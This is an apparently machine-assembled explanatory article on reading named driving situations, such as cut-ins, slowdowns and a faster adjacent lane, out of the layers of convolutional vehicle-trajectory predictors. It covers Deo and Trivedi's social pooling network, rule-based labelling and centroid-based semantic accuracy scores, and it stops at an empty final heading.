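# Semantic interpretability of convolutional trajectory predictors for autonomous vehicles

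## Convolutional networks that predict vehicle motion

A trajectory predictor is a model that estimates a vehicle's future positions, usually for the next few seconds, from recent tracks, a map or camera images. An autonomous vehicle needs these predictions to plan maneuvers such as lane changes, which depend on what the vehicles ahead and behind will do. The first predictors that learned from data were mostly recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, and convolutional networks, which are best known for image recognition.

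A convolutional network that predicts vehicle motion computes its forecast through thousands of unnamed intermediate numbers. People instead explain traffic by events, such as a car braking because somebody cut in or because the lane ahead slowed down. Research on semantic interpretability tries to connect these explanations to the network's computation by finding out whether named driving situations or road features (semantic categories) correspond to anything in the intermediate numbers. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe (2022) give a practical motive in *Methods, Systems, and Apparatuses for User-Understandable Explainable Learning Models*, a General Motors patent application. They write that accuracy, which measures how well a model predicts, is often not enough for a user who wants to know why the model produced a certain output. Their example for vehicle trajectories is the freeway traffic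 network from Deo and Trivedi's (2018) *Convolutional Social Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction*.

### The prediction task

Okanovic, Stolz and Hillbrand (2024) give a general definition of motion prediction in *Toward Explainability in Urban Motion Prediction*. A vehicle's state S(t) consists of its mechanical quantities at time t, such as position, velocity and acceleration, in a fixed coordinate frame. A trajectory is a set of these states with their timestamps. At time t, the predictor receives the trajectory from t − Δτ to t and context I(t), which can be anything relevant to the problem. It outputs the trajectory from t to t + ΔT. The designer chooses Δτ and ΔT. Deo and Trivedi use only two coordinates as the state, set Δτ to 3 seconds and ΔT to 5 seconds, and use the tracks of nearby vehicles as context.

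The same past motion can lead to different futures. A driver who closes fast on a slower car may brake or pull out, and the last 3 seconds of motion may not show which. Many predictors therefore output a probability distribution that covers several distinct futures, called a multi-modal prediction.

Convolutional predictors take three main forms of input. The first is vehicle tracks, which are lists of coordinates that another system has extracted and the designer arranges on a grid. The second is the raster map, a top-down image that shows lanes, road edges and vehicles as coloured shapes. *TaPD* (2026) describes early systems that drew the traffic and a detailed road map into such an image and used a convolutional network to compute trajectories from it. The third is camera video, in which the vehicles and lanes are not marked in advance. The form of input affects how much we learn from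 finding that a layer carries a quantity such as the distance to the car ahead. This is unsurprising if the network receives every neighbour's coordinates, but if it receives only pixels, the finding would mean that the network had learned to compute the distance during training.

### Layers, activations, convolution and pooling

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. Deo and Trivedi use a function that leaves positive sums unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.1. The function's output is the unit's activation for that input, and the activations of a whole layer form a vector. Training adjusts the weights until the network's output fits the recorded trajectories, but it doesn't directly constrain what units in the middle layers represent.

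In a fully connected layer, every unit has a separate weight for every input, whereas a convolutional layer uses small filters. In the standard arrangement described in *Exploiting Contextual Information with Deep Neural Networks* (2020), the layer applies each of its filters, 64 for instance, in the same way at every position, and each filter produces its own grid of activations, called an activation map.

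Weight sharing lets a convolutional filter detect the same pattern anywhere on the road. Suppose a lane is divided into cells, with 1 for a cell that contains a car and 0 for an empty one. A filter with the weights (1, −1, 1), moved along the lane 1 0 1 1 0, gives 2, 0, 0. The 2 marks a gap of one car length between two cars. If all the traffic moves one cell along, to 0 1 0 1 1, the filter gives −1, 2, 0, so the 2 also moves one place along. A fully connected layer would have to learn the gap separately for each place on the road. A person chose the weights in this example and knows what they respond to, but a trained network's weights come from optimisation, and nobody has written down what they respond to.

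Pooling layers usually follow convolutional ones and have no weights. *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans* (2026) gives the example of a max-pooling layer with 2 × 2 windows and a step of two, which keeps the largest of the four numbers in each window and so halves the map's height and width. The output still shows that a filter responded strongly somewhere in a window, but the exact position is lost.

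### Meaning built in and meaning read out

Engineers can make a network use named categories from the start. Okanovic and colleagues survey such methods for motion prediction and group them by whether the designer's knowledge enters through the data, the architecture or the training objective. The earlier surveys of explainability in driving that they found dealt with generating explanations instead. Researchers can also keep a trained network's weights fixed and test whether a category is recoverable from its activations.

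Deo and Trivedi built named manoeuvres, such as "left lane change", into their network's architecture and training objective, so the network outputs a probability for each one. It has no output for "another vehicle is cutting in", so Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe had to read cut-ins out of a layer that nobody had designed to represent them.

The manoeuvre supports a stronger claim about what shapes the predicted path than a category read out of a layer does. The network's design feeds the manoeuvre into the part that generates the path, so changing the manoeuvre can change the path. The category may also affect the path, or it may be a by-product of the input that later layers don't use.

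### Convolutional social pooling, step by step

The network uses a coordinate system centered on the predicted vehicle's position at time t, with one axis along the freeway and the other across it. This makes the input independent of the sensor that recorded it and of the road's curvature, provided another system estimates the lanes. The input covers the predicted vehicle and every vehicle within 90 feet ahead or behind, in its own lane and the two adjacent ones.

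Each vehicle's track goes through an LSTM (long short-term memory), a recurrent network that processes the positions one at a time and updates a state vector at each step. The final state has 64 numbers, which should summarise how that vehicle has been moving. All vehicles share the same LSTM weights, so the tenth number, for example, has the same role for a truck on the left as for a car in front.

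These summaries don't include the vehicles' positions relative to one another. To add this information, Deo and Trivedi place a grid of 13 rows and 3 columns around the predicted vehicle. Each column is a lane, and the rows are spaced 15 feet apart, about one car length, from 90 feet behind the vehicle to 90 feet ahead. Each neighbour's 64 numbers go into the cell that the neighbour occupies. The resulting grid of numbers is called the social tensor, an idea from earlier work on pedestrians in crowds. According to *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021), the pedestrian model applied a fully connected layer and summation to its social tensor, and Deo and Trivedi replaced these with convolution and max-pooling.

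The layer sizes in the table come from *Vehicle trajectory prediction based on spatio-temporal information fusion in crowded driving scenario*, which describes a later model built on this network. The encoder and decoder details come from Deo and Trivedi.

| Stage | Operation | Size of the output |
|---|---|---|
| Track of one vehicle | 3 seconds, five positions a second | 16 × 2 |
| Recurrent encoder | final LSTM state | 64 |
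| Social tensor | states placed on the grid | 13 × 3 × 64 |
| First convolution | 64 filters of 3 × 3 cells | 11 × 1 × 64 |
| Second convolution | 16 filters of 3 × 1 cells | 9 × 1 × 16 |
| Max-pooling | windows of two rows | 5 × 1 × 16 |
| Social context encoding | the same numbers as one list | 80 |
| Vehicle dynamics encoding | predicted vehicle's own state through a fully connected layer | 32 |
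| Trajectory encoding | both encodings joined | 112 |

The first convolution has 36,864 weights, because each of its 64 filters covers 3 × 3 cells with 64 numbers in each cell. A fully connected layer with the same number of outputs would have about 1.76 million weights.

The sizes also affect how this network can represent "cut-in from the left". The first layer's filters are three cells wide and the grid has three lanes, so each filter spans the whole road and its output has only one column. From there on, the activation maps have no left or right side, so any information about which side a vehicle is on must be encoded in which filters respond and how strongly. The network preserves position along the road better, but only coarsely. After pooling, each filter has five values left, and each value depends on up to six rows, or about 90 feet of road.

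The trajectory encoding is the last point before the decoder and the first that combines the social context with the vehicle's own motion. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe attached their semantic categories there based on expert judgement, without computing which layer was best.

The decoder uses six manoeuvre classes, which combine three lateral manoeuvres (keep lane, change left, change right) with two longitudinal ones (normal driving, braking). A vehicle counts as changing lanes from 4 seconds before it crosses the line until 4 seconds after. It counts as braking if its average speed over the next 5 seconds is below 0.8 times its present speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that will average 15 over the next 5 seconds therefore counts as braking, even if the driver has not yet touched the pedal.

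From the trajectory encoding the decoder computes one set of probabilities for the lateral classes and another for the longitudinal ones, and multiplies them to get the probability of each combination. It then joins the encoding to a code for one of the six manoeuvres and runs a second LSTM, with a state of 128 numbers, over 25 future steps. At every step this LSTM outputs the parameters of a two-dimensional Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution that gives a most likely position and a spread around it. With X for the input tracks, Y for the future positions and mᵢ for the manoeuvres, the whole forecast is

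P(Y | X) = Σᵢ P(Y | mᵢ, X) · P(mᵢ | X).

Each training example shows only the manoeuvre that the driver performed, so the training objective uses only that manoeuvre's term in the sum. The objective is the negative logarithm of P(Y | m_true, X) · P(m_true | X), which splits into a penalty for a poor path prediction and a penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct manoeuvre. The second penalty trains the network's manoeuvre outputs to match the named manoeuvres.

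Deo and Trivedi trained and tested the network on NGSIM, a public collection of vehicle tracks from two American freeways, US-101 and I-80. The dataset holds 45 minutes of traffic from each road at ten frames a second, in equal parts mild, moderate and congested. They kept a quarter of the trajectories for testing. Their results are dated, but they show what each component contributed. The first two columns of numbers give the root mean squared error (RMSE) in metres. The last gives the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when the predicted distribution puts more probability on the path the vehicle took.

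| Model | RMSE at 1 s | RMSE at 5 s | Negative log-likelihood at 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | 0.73 | 6.68 | 7.76 |
| LSTM, no neighbours | 0.68 | 6.27 | 4.99 |
| Fully connected social pooling | 0.65 | 4.55 | 4.54 |
| Convolutional social pooling | 0.61 | 4.37 | 4.51 |
| The same with manoeuvre classes | 0.62 | 4.52 | 4.22 |

Most of the gain comes from including neighbouring vehicles. Without them, the LSTM's predictions at 5 seconds are barely better than assuming that every vehicle keeps its present speed. Adding manoeuvre classes makes the error in metres slightly worse but the likelihood clearly better. Deo and Trivedi attribute part of the increase in error to misclassified manoeuvres, since they score only the path of the most probable manoeuvre. They also note that the error in metres favours models that average possible paths. A driver about to overtake may speed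 up and go either left or right, but the average of the two is to speed up in lane, where the driver cannot overtake. The later model whose layer sizes appear above has a reported RMSE about 20% lower than the original network's, and their computing times differ by about 3 milliseconds.

### Convolution in motion prediction since then

*Maneuver-based Trajectory Prediction for Self-driving Cars Using Spatio-temporal Convolutional Networks* (Mersch, Höllen et al., 2021) uses convolution across both time and neighbouring vehicles, with no recurrent network to handle time. The input is a block of 4 × 8 × 30 numbers, which gives two position coordinates, speed and acceleration for the target and up to seven neighbours over 30 frames. Four convolutional layers reduce this block to 96 numbers. One copy of the architecture classifies the manoeuvre for each of the next 5 seconds, and a second, trained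 separately, predicts the positions with those manoeuvres as an extra input. The filters treat the neighbours as interchangeable, although a car in front means something different from a car behind on the right. Mersch and colleagues suppose that the network recovers this difference from edge effects in so small a grid, but they support this hypothesis about what the layers encode only indirectly, with experiments on prediction performance.

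Grid designs had drawn criticism before that. *Maneuver-Aware Pooling for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* cites an objection from work on pedestrian motion that grid pooling is hand-crafted, slow, and fails to capture the wider scene. Convolutional social pooling, for example, leaves a vehicle 100 feet ahead out of its input. *TaPD* notes that raster maps, which draw the road as an image, can obscure which lane connects to which. It describes encoding lanes as lines or graphs as the mainstream approach by 2026.

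The models that lead the benchmarks now rely on attention, a mechanism that computes for each element of the input how much weight to give every other element, however far apart they are in time or space. *Mind the Noise* (2026) names four such models, SEPT, FutureNet-LOF, SIMPL and DeMo++, as the state of the art among those that model interaction between vehicles. It places convolutional networks in the first generation of learned predictors, but describes them as particularly good at capturing local patterns, such as short-term interactions between nearby vehicles. It claims that attention is more accurate than recurrent networks, but this comparison does not measure how much accuracy is lost by using convolution. Even so, the leading models no longer use the design of networks like Deo and Trivedi's, so findings about semantic categories in those networks may not apply to them.

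### Why a low error does not show what a network has learned

At 5 seconds, the prediction error was 4.55 metres with fully connected social pooling and 4.37 metres with the convolutional version. Deo and Trivedi suspected that the two networks differed more in what they had learned about traffic than these errors suggested, so they changed the data to test this. They numbered the grid cells in the predicted vehicle's own lane, then removed every example with a vehicle in an odd cell from the training set and every example with a vehicle in an even cell from the test set. The test traffic was therefore very similar to the training traffic, but the vehicles in that lane were always about a car length away from the positions seen in training.

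The fully connected network's error rose almost to that of the LSTM that receives no information about neighbouring vehicles, while the convolutional network's error rose much less. What the fully connected network had learned about a car two lengths ahead was evidently of little use for a car three lengths ahead. The ordinary test could not show this because the same cells were occupied in training and testing.

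The experiment distinguishes between two networks with similar errors, but it does not show what the better one has learned in terms a driver would use. In one scene that Deo and Trivedi plot, the vehicles ahead are slowing down, and the network predicts that the following car will brake, although the car's own motion so far gives no sign of it. Some layer may distinguish slowing traffic from other reasons to brake, such as a vehicle cutting in, or the network may only react to a slow vehicle in one of the cells in front, however it got there. The predicted path could be the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires comparing the network's activations across scenes in which someone has labelled the situation.

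## Turning driving data into semantic labels

The data used to train Deo and Trivedi's network have no labels for situations such as cut-ins, so researchers have to add them afterwards. They use the labels to average a layer's activations within each category, to train a small network that outputs categories, and to score the results. Labeling errors affect all three steps. For example, if the rule for "slowdown" also includes drivers who accelerate toward the car in front, a high score means only that the layer separates this mixture from other scenes.

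People or a program can assign the labels. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe's patent application, filed in 2020, allows both, as does *Why are you predicting this class?* (2021), a conference paper that extends a driving-comfort network and a trajectory predictor in the same way. For freeway traffic, Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe wrote rules that a program applied.

### What the rules can use

For the Federal Highway Administration's *US Highway 101 Dataset* (2007), eight synchronised cameras on a 36-storey building filmed freeway traffic, and software turned the video into vehicle tracks. According to *An LSTM Network for Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2018), the data also identify each vehicle's lane and the vehicle ahead of it at every time step. Deo and Trivedi's network receives only coordinates, but a labelling rule can use the lane and lead-vehicle columns too. These show when a car has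 changed lanes or a new car has appeared in front of another, though the data do not record the drivers' reasons.

### The six categories

Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe define six categories for the freeway. "Vehicle ahead" means the next vehicle in the predicted vehicle's own lane.

| Semantic category | Condition for the label |
|---|---|
| Open road | The vehicle ahead is more than 90 feet away |
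| Cut-in left | The predicted vehicle keeps its lane, and a new vehicle from the left lane becomes the vehicle ahead, within 90 feet |
| Cut-in right | The same, with a new vehicle from the right lane |
| Slowdown | The predicted vehicle keeps its lane behind the same vehicle, both are moving, the road is not open, and the gap shrinks by more than 15% between two frames |
| Left lane faster | The vehicles 0 to 90 feet ahead in the left lane have a higher mean speed than the vehicle ahead |
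| Right lane faster | The same for the right lane |

The cut-in rules depend on where the new vehicle came from, because the vehicle ahead can also change when the current one leaves the lane. The next car then becomes the vehicle ahead, but it was already in the lane, so neither cut-in label applies. The rules also include a 4-second interval, probably borrowed from Deo and Trivedi's definition of a lane change. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe don't specify whether this interval comes before or after the moment of prediction.

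Suppose a car is following another at 60 feet and the gap shrinks to 50. The reduction is 10/60, or 16.7%, so the scene gets the slowdown label. The rule doesn't specify the time between the two frames. Closing 10 feet in a tenth of a second would take a speed difference of 68 miles per hour, so the program presumably compares frames further apart.

The "slowdown" label can apply even when the car in front holds its speed, because the gap also shrinks if the driver behind speeds up. The rule also requires the time headway, which is the gap divided by the speed of the car behind, to fall, so the label may no longer apply once the driver behind has braked. If the gap shrinks from 60 to 50 feet while that driver stays at 40 feet per second, the headway falls from 1.5 to 1.25 seconds. If the driver has instead braked to 30 feet per second by the time the gap is 50 feet, the headway has risen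 to 1.67 seconds and the label no longer applies.

The application defines "left lane faster" in two ways. Its pseudocode averages the speeds of all vehicles in the lane to the left, whereas the later definition, given with the freeway experiment, averages only those 0 to 90 feet ahead. The two can disagree. For example, if the vehicle ahead is travelling at 40 feet per second, and the left lane has two cars close ahead doing 44 and 48 and two further back doing 20 and 24, the left lane is faster under the later definition, with a mean of 46, but slower under the pseudocode, with a mean of 34. The later definition is closer to what a driver would look at before moving over, and it was probably used to produce the published label counts. Neither version covers an empty left lane, which has no mean speed, although an empty lane may be the best reason to change lanes.

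### What changes when a threshold moves

With a 20% threshold, the gap that shrinks from 60 to 50 feet would no longer count as a slowdown. Even at 15%, a 10-foot reduction counts only if the original gap was less than about 67 feet. A car that closes from 80 feet to 70 gets no label because its gap has shrunk by only 12.5%.

The 90-foot threshold affects several categories at once, since both cut-ins and slowdowns require that the road is not open. If the limit dropped to 60 feet, every car following at 60 to 90 feet would count as "open road", and any cut-in or slowdown at that distance would lose its label. A fixed distance also corresponds to different time gaps at different speeds. At 60 miles per hour, a driver 95 feet behind another car is only about 1.1 seconds away from it, which few people would call an open road, but it gets that label under this rule.

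Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe report results for only one set of thresholds, so readers can't tell how much the choice of thresholds matters. Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, measured this effect for attention-based predictors, but with simpler labels that sort the motion of single road users into bins. Speeds below 25 km/h are low, 25 to 50 moderate, and above 50 high. A path is straight if its heading changes by less than 15 degrees in total. A vehicle is decelerating if it covers less than 0.9 times the distance it would have covered at its initial speed, and accelerating if it covers more than 1.1 times. These bins don't account for other vehicles, so they can't represent a cut-in.

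Taş and Wagner took the difference between a network's activations for slow and for fast road users and added it, at varying strengths, to the activations for other samples. They then measured how closely the change in predicted speed followed a straight line as the strength increased. The fit depended heavily on how they defined "low" and "high" speed. With "low" below 25 km/h and "high" above 50, R² was 0.984, where 1 is a perfect fit. Using the moderate bin as "high" gave 0.987, but using it as "low" gave −0.734, which is worse than a flat line. The drop may be because the second change leaves out the slow bin, which contains 62% of the samples in their Waymo driving data.

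The same thresholds can also divide two datasets very differently. In the Waymo data, 4% of the samples fall in the "backwards" speed bin, compared with 24% in Argoverse 2, another urban driving dataset. Taş and Wagner take such differences as a sign that the datasets cover different driving environments, but it seems unlikely that a quarter of road users were reversing. About half of the Argoverse 2 samples are stationary, and small errors in a parked car's position could produce a negative speed.

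### How often each label occurs

The counts that Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe give for their six categories are very uneven.

| Semantic category | Training samples | Test samples |
|---|---|---|
| Open road | 981,621 | 199,067 |
| Cut-in left | 45,472 | 11,984 |
| Cut-in right | 181,363 | 37,191 |
| Slowdown | 51,534 | 20,463 |
| Left lane faster | 3,117,826 | 806,516 |
| Right lane faster | 3,048,345 | 818,220 |

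The training data contains about 69 samples with a faster left lane for every left cut-in. The rule for faster lanes has no minimum difference, so a lane that is faster by a fraction of a mile per hour gets the label. Drivers seldom change lanes, so in most of these samples the faster lane can't have been a reason for a lane change. The label records that the lane was faster at the time, whether or not the driver cared.

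Many samples show the same event, because Deo and Trivedi cut the recordings into 8-second segments that start a tenth of a second apart. A situation that lasts 4 seconds therefore appears in 40 samples. If each left cut-in kept its label for 4 seconds, the 45,472 training samples would come from roughly 1,100 cut-ins. That is still a useful number, but the samples are far less varied than 45,472 separate cut-ins would be.

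Cut-ins from the right outnumber those from the left by four to one in the training set and three to one in the test set. The direction of lane changes explains much of this. *Intention-aware Long Horizon Trajectory Prediction of Surrounding Vehicles using Dual LSTM Networks* (2019) counts 914 lane changes on I-80, 694 of them to the left, and a car that moves left enters its new lane from the right. *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) notes that both recorded stretches of road also have an on-ramp, and drivers who join there keep moving left. *Beyond RMSE* (2022) finds that 258 of the 2,935 vehicles in its validation and test data entered by a ramp. A network trained on these roads therefore has fewer cut-ins from the left to learn from, and there are fewer labeled examples to use when looking for that concept in the network.

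Rare categories also make plain accuracy misleading. The test set must contain at least 818,220 samples, so left cut-ins make up at most 1.5% of it. A classifier that always predicted "no left cut-in" would be right at least 98.5% of the time. *SCALE-Net* (2020) dealt with a similar imbalance, between lane changes and lane keeping, by discarding most of the data to balance the three manoeuvres. This is harder with the six categories because one sample can carry several labels. Discarding scenes with a faster left lane, for example, would also discard the cut-ins in them.

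### Overlapping and merged categories

Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe label each sample with six yes-or-no answers. If a driver is behind a slowing car while both neighbouring lanes move faster, three of the answers are yes. An explanation can therefore combine several reasons or rule one out. For example, it can attribute a left lane change to the faster left lane and not to another vehicle cutting in. Some combinations are impossible, because an open road by definition excludes both a cut-in and a slowdown. All six answers can also be no, as when a car follows another steadily at 60 feet with slower traffic on both sides, even though its driver is responding to the car in front.

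Overlap between categories is a problem for any measure that requires one category per sample. A scene that is both a slowdown and a case of a faster left lane contributes to the average activations of both categories, and it is unclear which average its activations should be closest to.

Categories can also be merged. In the application's example, "a pedestrian is crossing" and "an animal is crossing" become "a vulnerable road user is crossing", which is true when either original label is true. Merging the two freeway cut-in categories would give between 181,363 and 226,835 training samples, depending on how often both labels occur together. The merged category would be four to five times as large as "cut-in left", but it would no longer indicate which side the other car is on.

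Combining event labels can blur a category, as happened with the driving-comfort network. Its data came with a list of 11 events, and Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe used 8 categories built from them. "Bikers" and "driving next to biker" presumably became "bicycle". "Other cars merging in our lane" and "other cars passing us" seem to have become "cut in", and one of the application's examples of a cut-in describes a passing car. The "cut in" category may therefore include cars that passed but stayed in their own lane, and so did not cut in.

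The application suggests that categories can be merged after the layers have been scored. However, fewer categories are easier to guess correctly by chance. A random guess among six equally common categories is right one time in six, and among four, one time in four. A higher score after merging is therefore weak evidence about the layer unless the comparison accounts for the easier task.

### Labels from the input and labels from outside it

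The predictor's training data did not include the six categories, but a program could compute most of them from the predictor's input coordinates. The open-road rule and the network's input both extend 90 feet, so "open road" means that the grid cells ahead in the middle lane are empty. Slowdowns and faster lanes take more work because the network has to derive speeds and changes in distance from successive positions, but the input contains enough information to do this. For the faster-lane rule, this is true only of the 90-foot version. The pseudocode version has no distance limit, so it can include cars outside the predictor's input.

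Cut-ins are less clear because the 4 seconds could fall before or after the moment of prediction, and so the label could test whether the network recognises a cut-in or whether it anticipates one. If the interval lies before that moment, a car that crossed the line 3.5 seconds earlier qualifies, but the crossing falls outside the network's 3 seconds of history. If the interval lies afterwards, the cut-in has not happened yet, and a layer can contain at most a forecast of it. One sample explanation in the application, "Vehicle slowed down because another vehicle might cut in", fits the second reading.

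The driving-comfort network's 24 inputs already include the events used to define its categories, so finding those categories in an early layer is very weak evidence of what the network learned. At the other extreme, some labels cannot be computed from vehicle tracks, such as whether a car is inside an intersection region on a map. *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles* (Kim, 2018) describes annotators who watched dashboard video and wrote down what the car did and why, for instance that it slowed for a red light.

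Human annotators can identify causes that the data don't record, and they don't have to apply a fixed threshold. But they have to infer the driver's motive from the video, two of them may disagree, and they can't label three million samples by hand. A rule is consistent, though it can be consistently wrong. Human labels also test whether a predictor that receives only coordinates distinguishes causes missing from its input. Such a predictor has no input for traffic lights, so a layer that separated stops at red lights from other stops would have to do so from the motion of the surrounding cars.

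## Measuring a layer's semantic accuracy with category averages

Once every sample has a label, a researcher can check whether samples with the same label produce similar activations. Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe average a layer's activations for each category and count how often a new sample's activations are closest to its own category's average. They use this count to choose which layer to read explanations from. *Why are you predicting this class?* also treats finding this layer as a separate step, before training the explanation part. The US patent office issued a patent on Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe's method in March 2024.

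### The calculation

A program runs each training sample through the frozen network once and records every layer's activations. For a convolutional layer, it can flatten all the activation maps into one vector, as *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (2023) does for image classifiers. The first convolution in Deo and Trivedi's network has an 11 × 1 × 64 output, so its vector would have 704 numbers.

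The centroid of category w in layer L is the average of these vectors over the training samples in that category:

A(L, w) = (1 / n_w) · Σ a_L(x), summed over all training samples x in w

Here a_L(x) is the layer's activation vector for sample x, and n_w is the number of training samples labelled w. Each centroid is a unit-by-unit average, so it has one number per unit in the layer. Five layers and two categories give ten centroids.

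The next step uses test samples, which play no part in the averages. For test sample i, f_L(i) is 1 if the sample's activations in layer L lie closer to the centroid of its own category than to any other centroid in that layer. Otherwise it is 0. With N test samples,

semantic accuracy(L) = (1 / N) · Σ f_L(i)

and the chosen layer, L*, is the one with the highest semantic accuracy.

The calculation doesn't use the network's output, so a layer can score 1.0 even if the network predicts badly. *Nearest Class-Center Simplification through Intermediate Layers* (2022) applies almost the same rule to classifiers, but counts how often the nearest centroid's class differs from the class the network outputs. Deo and Trivedi's network has no output for cut-ins, so that comparison isn't possible for them.

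### A worked example

The application illustrates the method with 100 samples, each giving the position and speed of the user's car and three others. Of the 80 training samples, 40 are labelled "another vehicle is cutting me in" and 40 are labelled "my road is open". The 20 test samples include 7 cut-ins and 13 open roads. The example network has five layers. The application prints the same four first-layer activations for three different samples, so the example has no results to calculate with.

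The activations below are therefore invented. Suppose a layer has two units, and their average activations are (0.7, 0.3) for cut-in samples and (0.2, 0.5) for open-road samples. The table shows four possible test samples, with straight-line distances.

| Label | Activations (invented) | Distance to cut-in centroid | Distance to open-road centroid | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in | (0.6, 0.2) | 0.14 | 0.50 | 1 |
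| Cut-in | (0.4, 0.5) | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Open road | (0.1, 0.6) | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1 |
| Open road | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0 |

If 5 of the 7 cut-ins and 12 of the 13 open roads lie closest to their own centroid, the layer gets 17 of 20 right, a semantic accuracy of 0.85. Always answering "open road" would get 13 of 20 right, or 0.65, without using the activations, so the layer's advantage is only 0.20.

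A layer could also reach 0.85 with all 13 open roads and only 4 of the 7 cut-ins, or with all 7 cut-ins and 10 open roads. Someone who wants to explain sudden braking would much prefer the layer that finds every cut-in. Averaging the two categories' separate scores gives that layer 0.88 and the one that misses three cut-ins 0.79. Always answering "open road" gets 0.50 on this measure. With only 20 test samples, a single sample changes the original score by 0.05, so small differences between layers could easily be due to chance.

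### Scores from a driving-comfort network

Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe report layer-by-layer scores for only one network, which predicts passengers' comfort, not trajectories. In *Adaptive Driving Agent*, Goldman, Harounian and colleagues (2020) describe how they trained it. Participants sat in a simulated taxi that drove a fixed route through San Francisco, with 11 planned events such as a jaywalker or a traffic jam. They could request changes such as "Less Speed" on a tablet, and the researchers took each request as a sign of discomfort.

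Each sample covers 5.5 seconds in 11 half-second frames. Each frame has 24 features, so the network receives 264 numbers. Thirteen features describe motion and traffic, including the car's speed and the distance to the car in front. The other eleven are the planned events. The network classifies each sample as satisfied or unsatisfied.

For this network, Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe computed centroids for eight categories: traffic, bicycle, pedestrian, open road, cut in, hazard, dense traffic and jaywalker. They used 72,432 training samples and 18,059 test samples. Guessing uniformly among the eight categories would give an accuracy of 0.125.

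| Layer, from input to output | Semantic accuracy | Multiple of uniform guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.942 | 7.5 |
| First pooling layer | 0.716 | 5.7 |
| Second pooling layer | 0.742 | 5.9 |
| Third pooling layer | 0.386 | 3.1 |
| First dense layer | 0.242 | 1.9 |
| Second dense layer | 0.139 | 1.1 |
| Third dense layer | 0.137 | 1.1 |

The last two dense (fully connected) layers score barely above uniform guessing and may do worse than always naming the same category. The application doesn't give the category sizes, but three of the eight categories seem to combine two events each. If every event produced the same number of samples, each of these three would contain 2/11 of the data, and always naming one of them would score 0.18.

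Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe chose the second pooling layer, which has the best score among the layers that the network computes. The input scored higher, so their rule, taken literally, would have selected it. They don't explain why they didn't choose the input, but an explanation read directly from it would use nothing the network had computed.

According to the application, the input scores high because its features include event information. All jaywalker samples have a 1 in the jaywalker feature, so they resemble one another before the network processes them. Comparing inputs with the category averages still misclassifies about 1,000 test samples, probably because the distance also includes features such as speed, which can vary a lot within a category. Much of the first two pooling layers' scores may also come from the event features. Scores for the same network with random weights would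 help separate this effect from the effect of training, but the application doesn't include any.

### Why the score falls towards the output

The comfort network only has to separate satisfied passengers from unsatisfied ones. If a cyclist and a jaywalker both make passengers uncomfortable, the two situations should lead to the same output, so training does little to make the later layers distinguish them.

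The nearest-centroid rule can hardly work at the output itself. Suppose the last dense layer produces a single number, close to 1 for satisfied passengers and close to 0 for unsatisfied ones. Each category's centroid is then roughly the share of its samples that the network classifies as satisfied, which might range from 0.95 for open road to 0.60 for jaywalker. Outputs near 1 are closest to the open-road centroid and outputs near 0 to the jaywalker centroid, so samples from the other six categories are never classified correctly. The score should therefore be near 0.125 even if the network used all the events correctly to predict comfort.

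The pattern is different when the categories are the classes a network was trained to output. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) found that such classes become easier to separate with each deeper layer. According to *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020), the last-layer activations of each class also gather around the class average as training continues, until the classifier behaves almost exactly like a nearest-centroid rule. A falling score in the comfort network therefore does not show that later layers are generally poor places to look for semantic categories. How well later layers separate the categories depends on whether the output requires the network to distinguish them.

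A trajectory predictor lies somewhere between these cases. Its training objective doesn't include cut-ins, but a cut-in often changes the path it has to predict. *Control-oriented Clustering of Visual Latent Representation* (2024) studies a similar case, a robot-control network that outputs actions and never receives class labels. The researchers divided the relative pose (two position coordinates and an angle) into 8 classes and found that the network's features clustered by class. The clusters also appeared with 64 and 216 classes, although one measure of clustering could get worse again with these larger numbers. Driving categories could cluster the same way in a trajectory predictor's later layers if they are as closely related to its output as the pose classes are to the robot's actions.

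### The missing computation for the trajectory predictor

Goldman-Shenhar and Baltaxe did not compute semantic accuracy for any layer of Deo and Trivedi's network. They relied on expert judgement and described the trajectory encoding as the only reasonable choice, because the network lacks the predicted vehicle's own information before that point and is an LSTM after it.

The argument is convincing for slowdowns. The network needs the past positions of both vehicles to tell whether the gap to the vehicle ahead has shrunk, and the trajectory encoding is the first layer that combines them. But "open road" requires only the current positions of the vehicles ahead, and "left lane faster" compares neighbouring vehicles with one another. The social context encoding, one step earlier, already draws on the information needed for both of these categories. Its 80 numbers make up most of the trajectory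 encoding, and the other 32, which describe the predicted vehicle, could lower the semantic accuracy for these categories by adding irrelevant differences to the distance.

An LSTM's state is a vector of activations, so the centroid formula applies to it, and the change to an LSTM isn't a strong reason to stop at the trajectory encoding either. The decoder's state might separate cut-ins better because it is closer to the predicted path, or worse because it has kept the braking but discarded the reason for it. The measure could help decide between these possibilities, and the labels needed to compute it already existed.

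The abstract of *Why are you predicting this class?* doesn't specify whether the researchers computed the best layer for both networks or only for the comfort network.

Later work on motion prediction has studied attention-based networks and used other measures. Taş and Wagner used linear classifiers, citing a finding that their accuracy is consistent with that of nearest-centroid classifiers. *RetroMotion* (2025) estimated that a predictor's last hidden activations, which are vectors of 512 numbers, occupy only between 32 and 272 dimensions. Each predicted trajectory's distribution is described by 272 parameters. This shows that the activations are compressed towards what the output requires, but the measurement involves no named driving situations. There appear to be no published centroid scores for a convolutional trajectory predictor, so it is not yet known whether the trajectory encoding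 is the best layer for the six freeway categories.

### Distance and unit scaling

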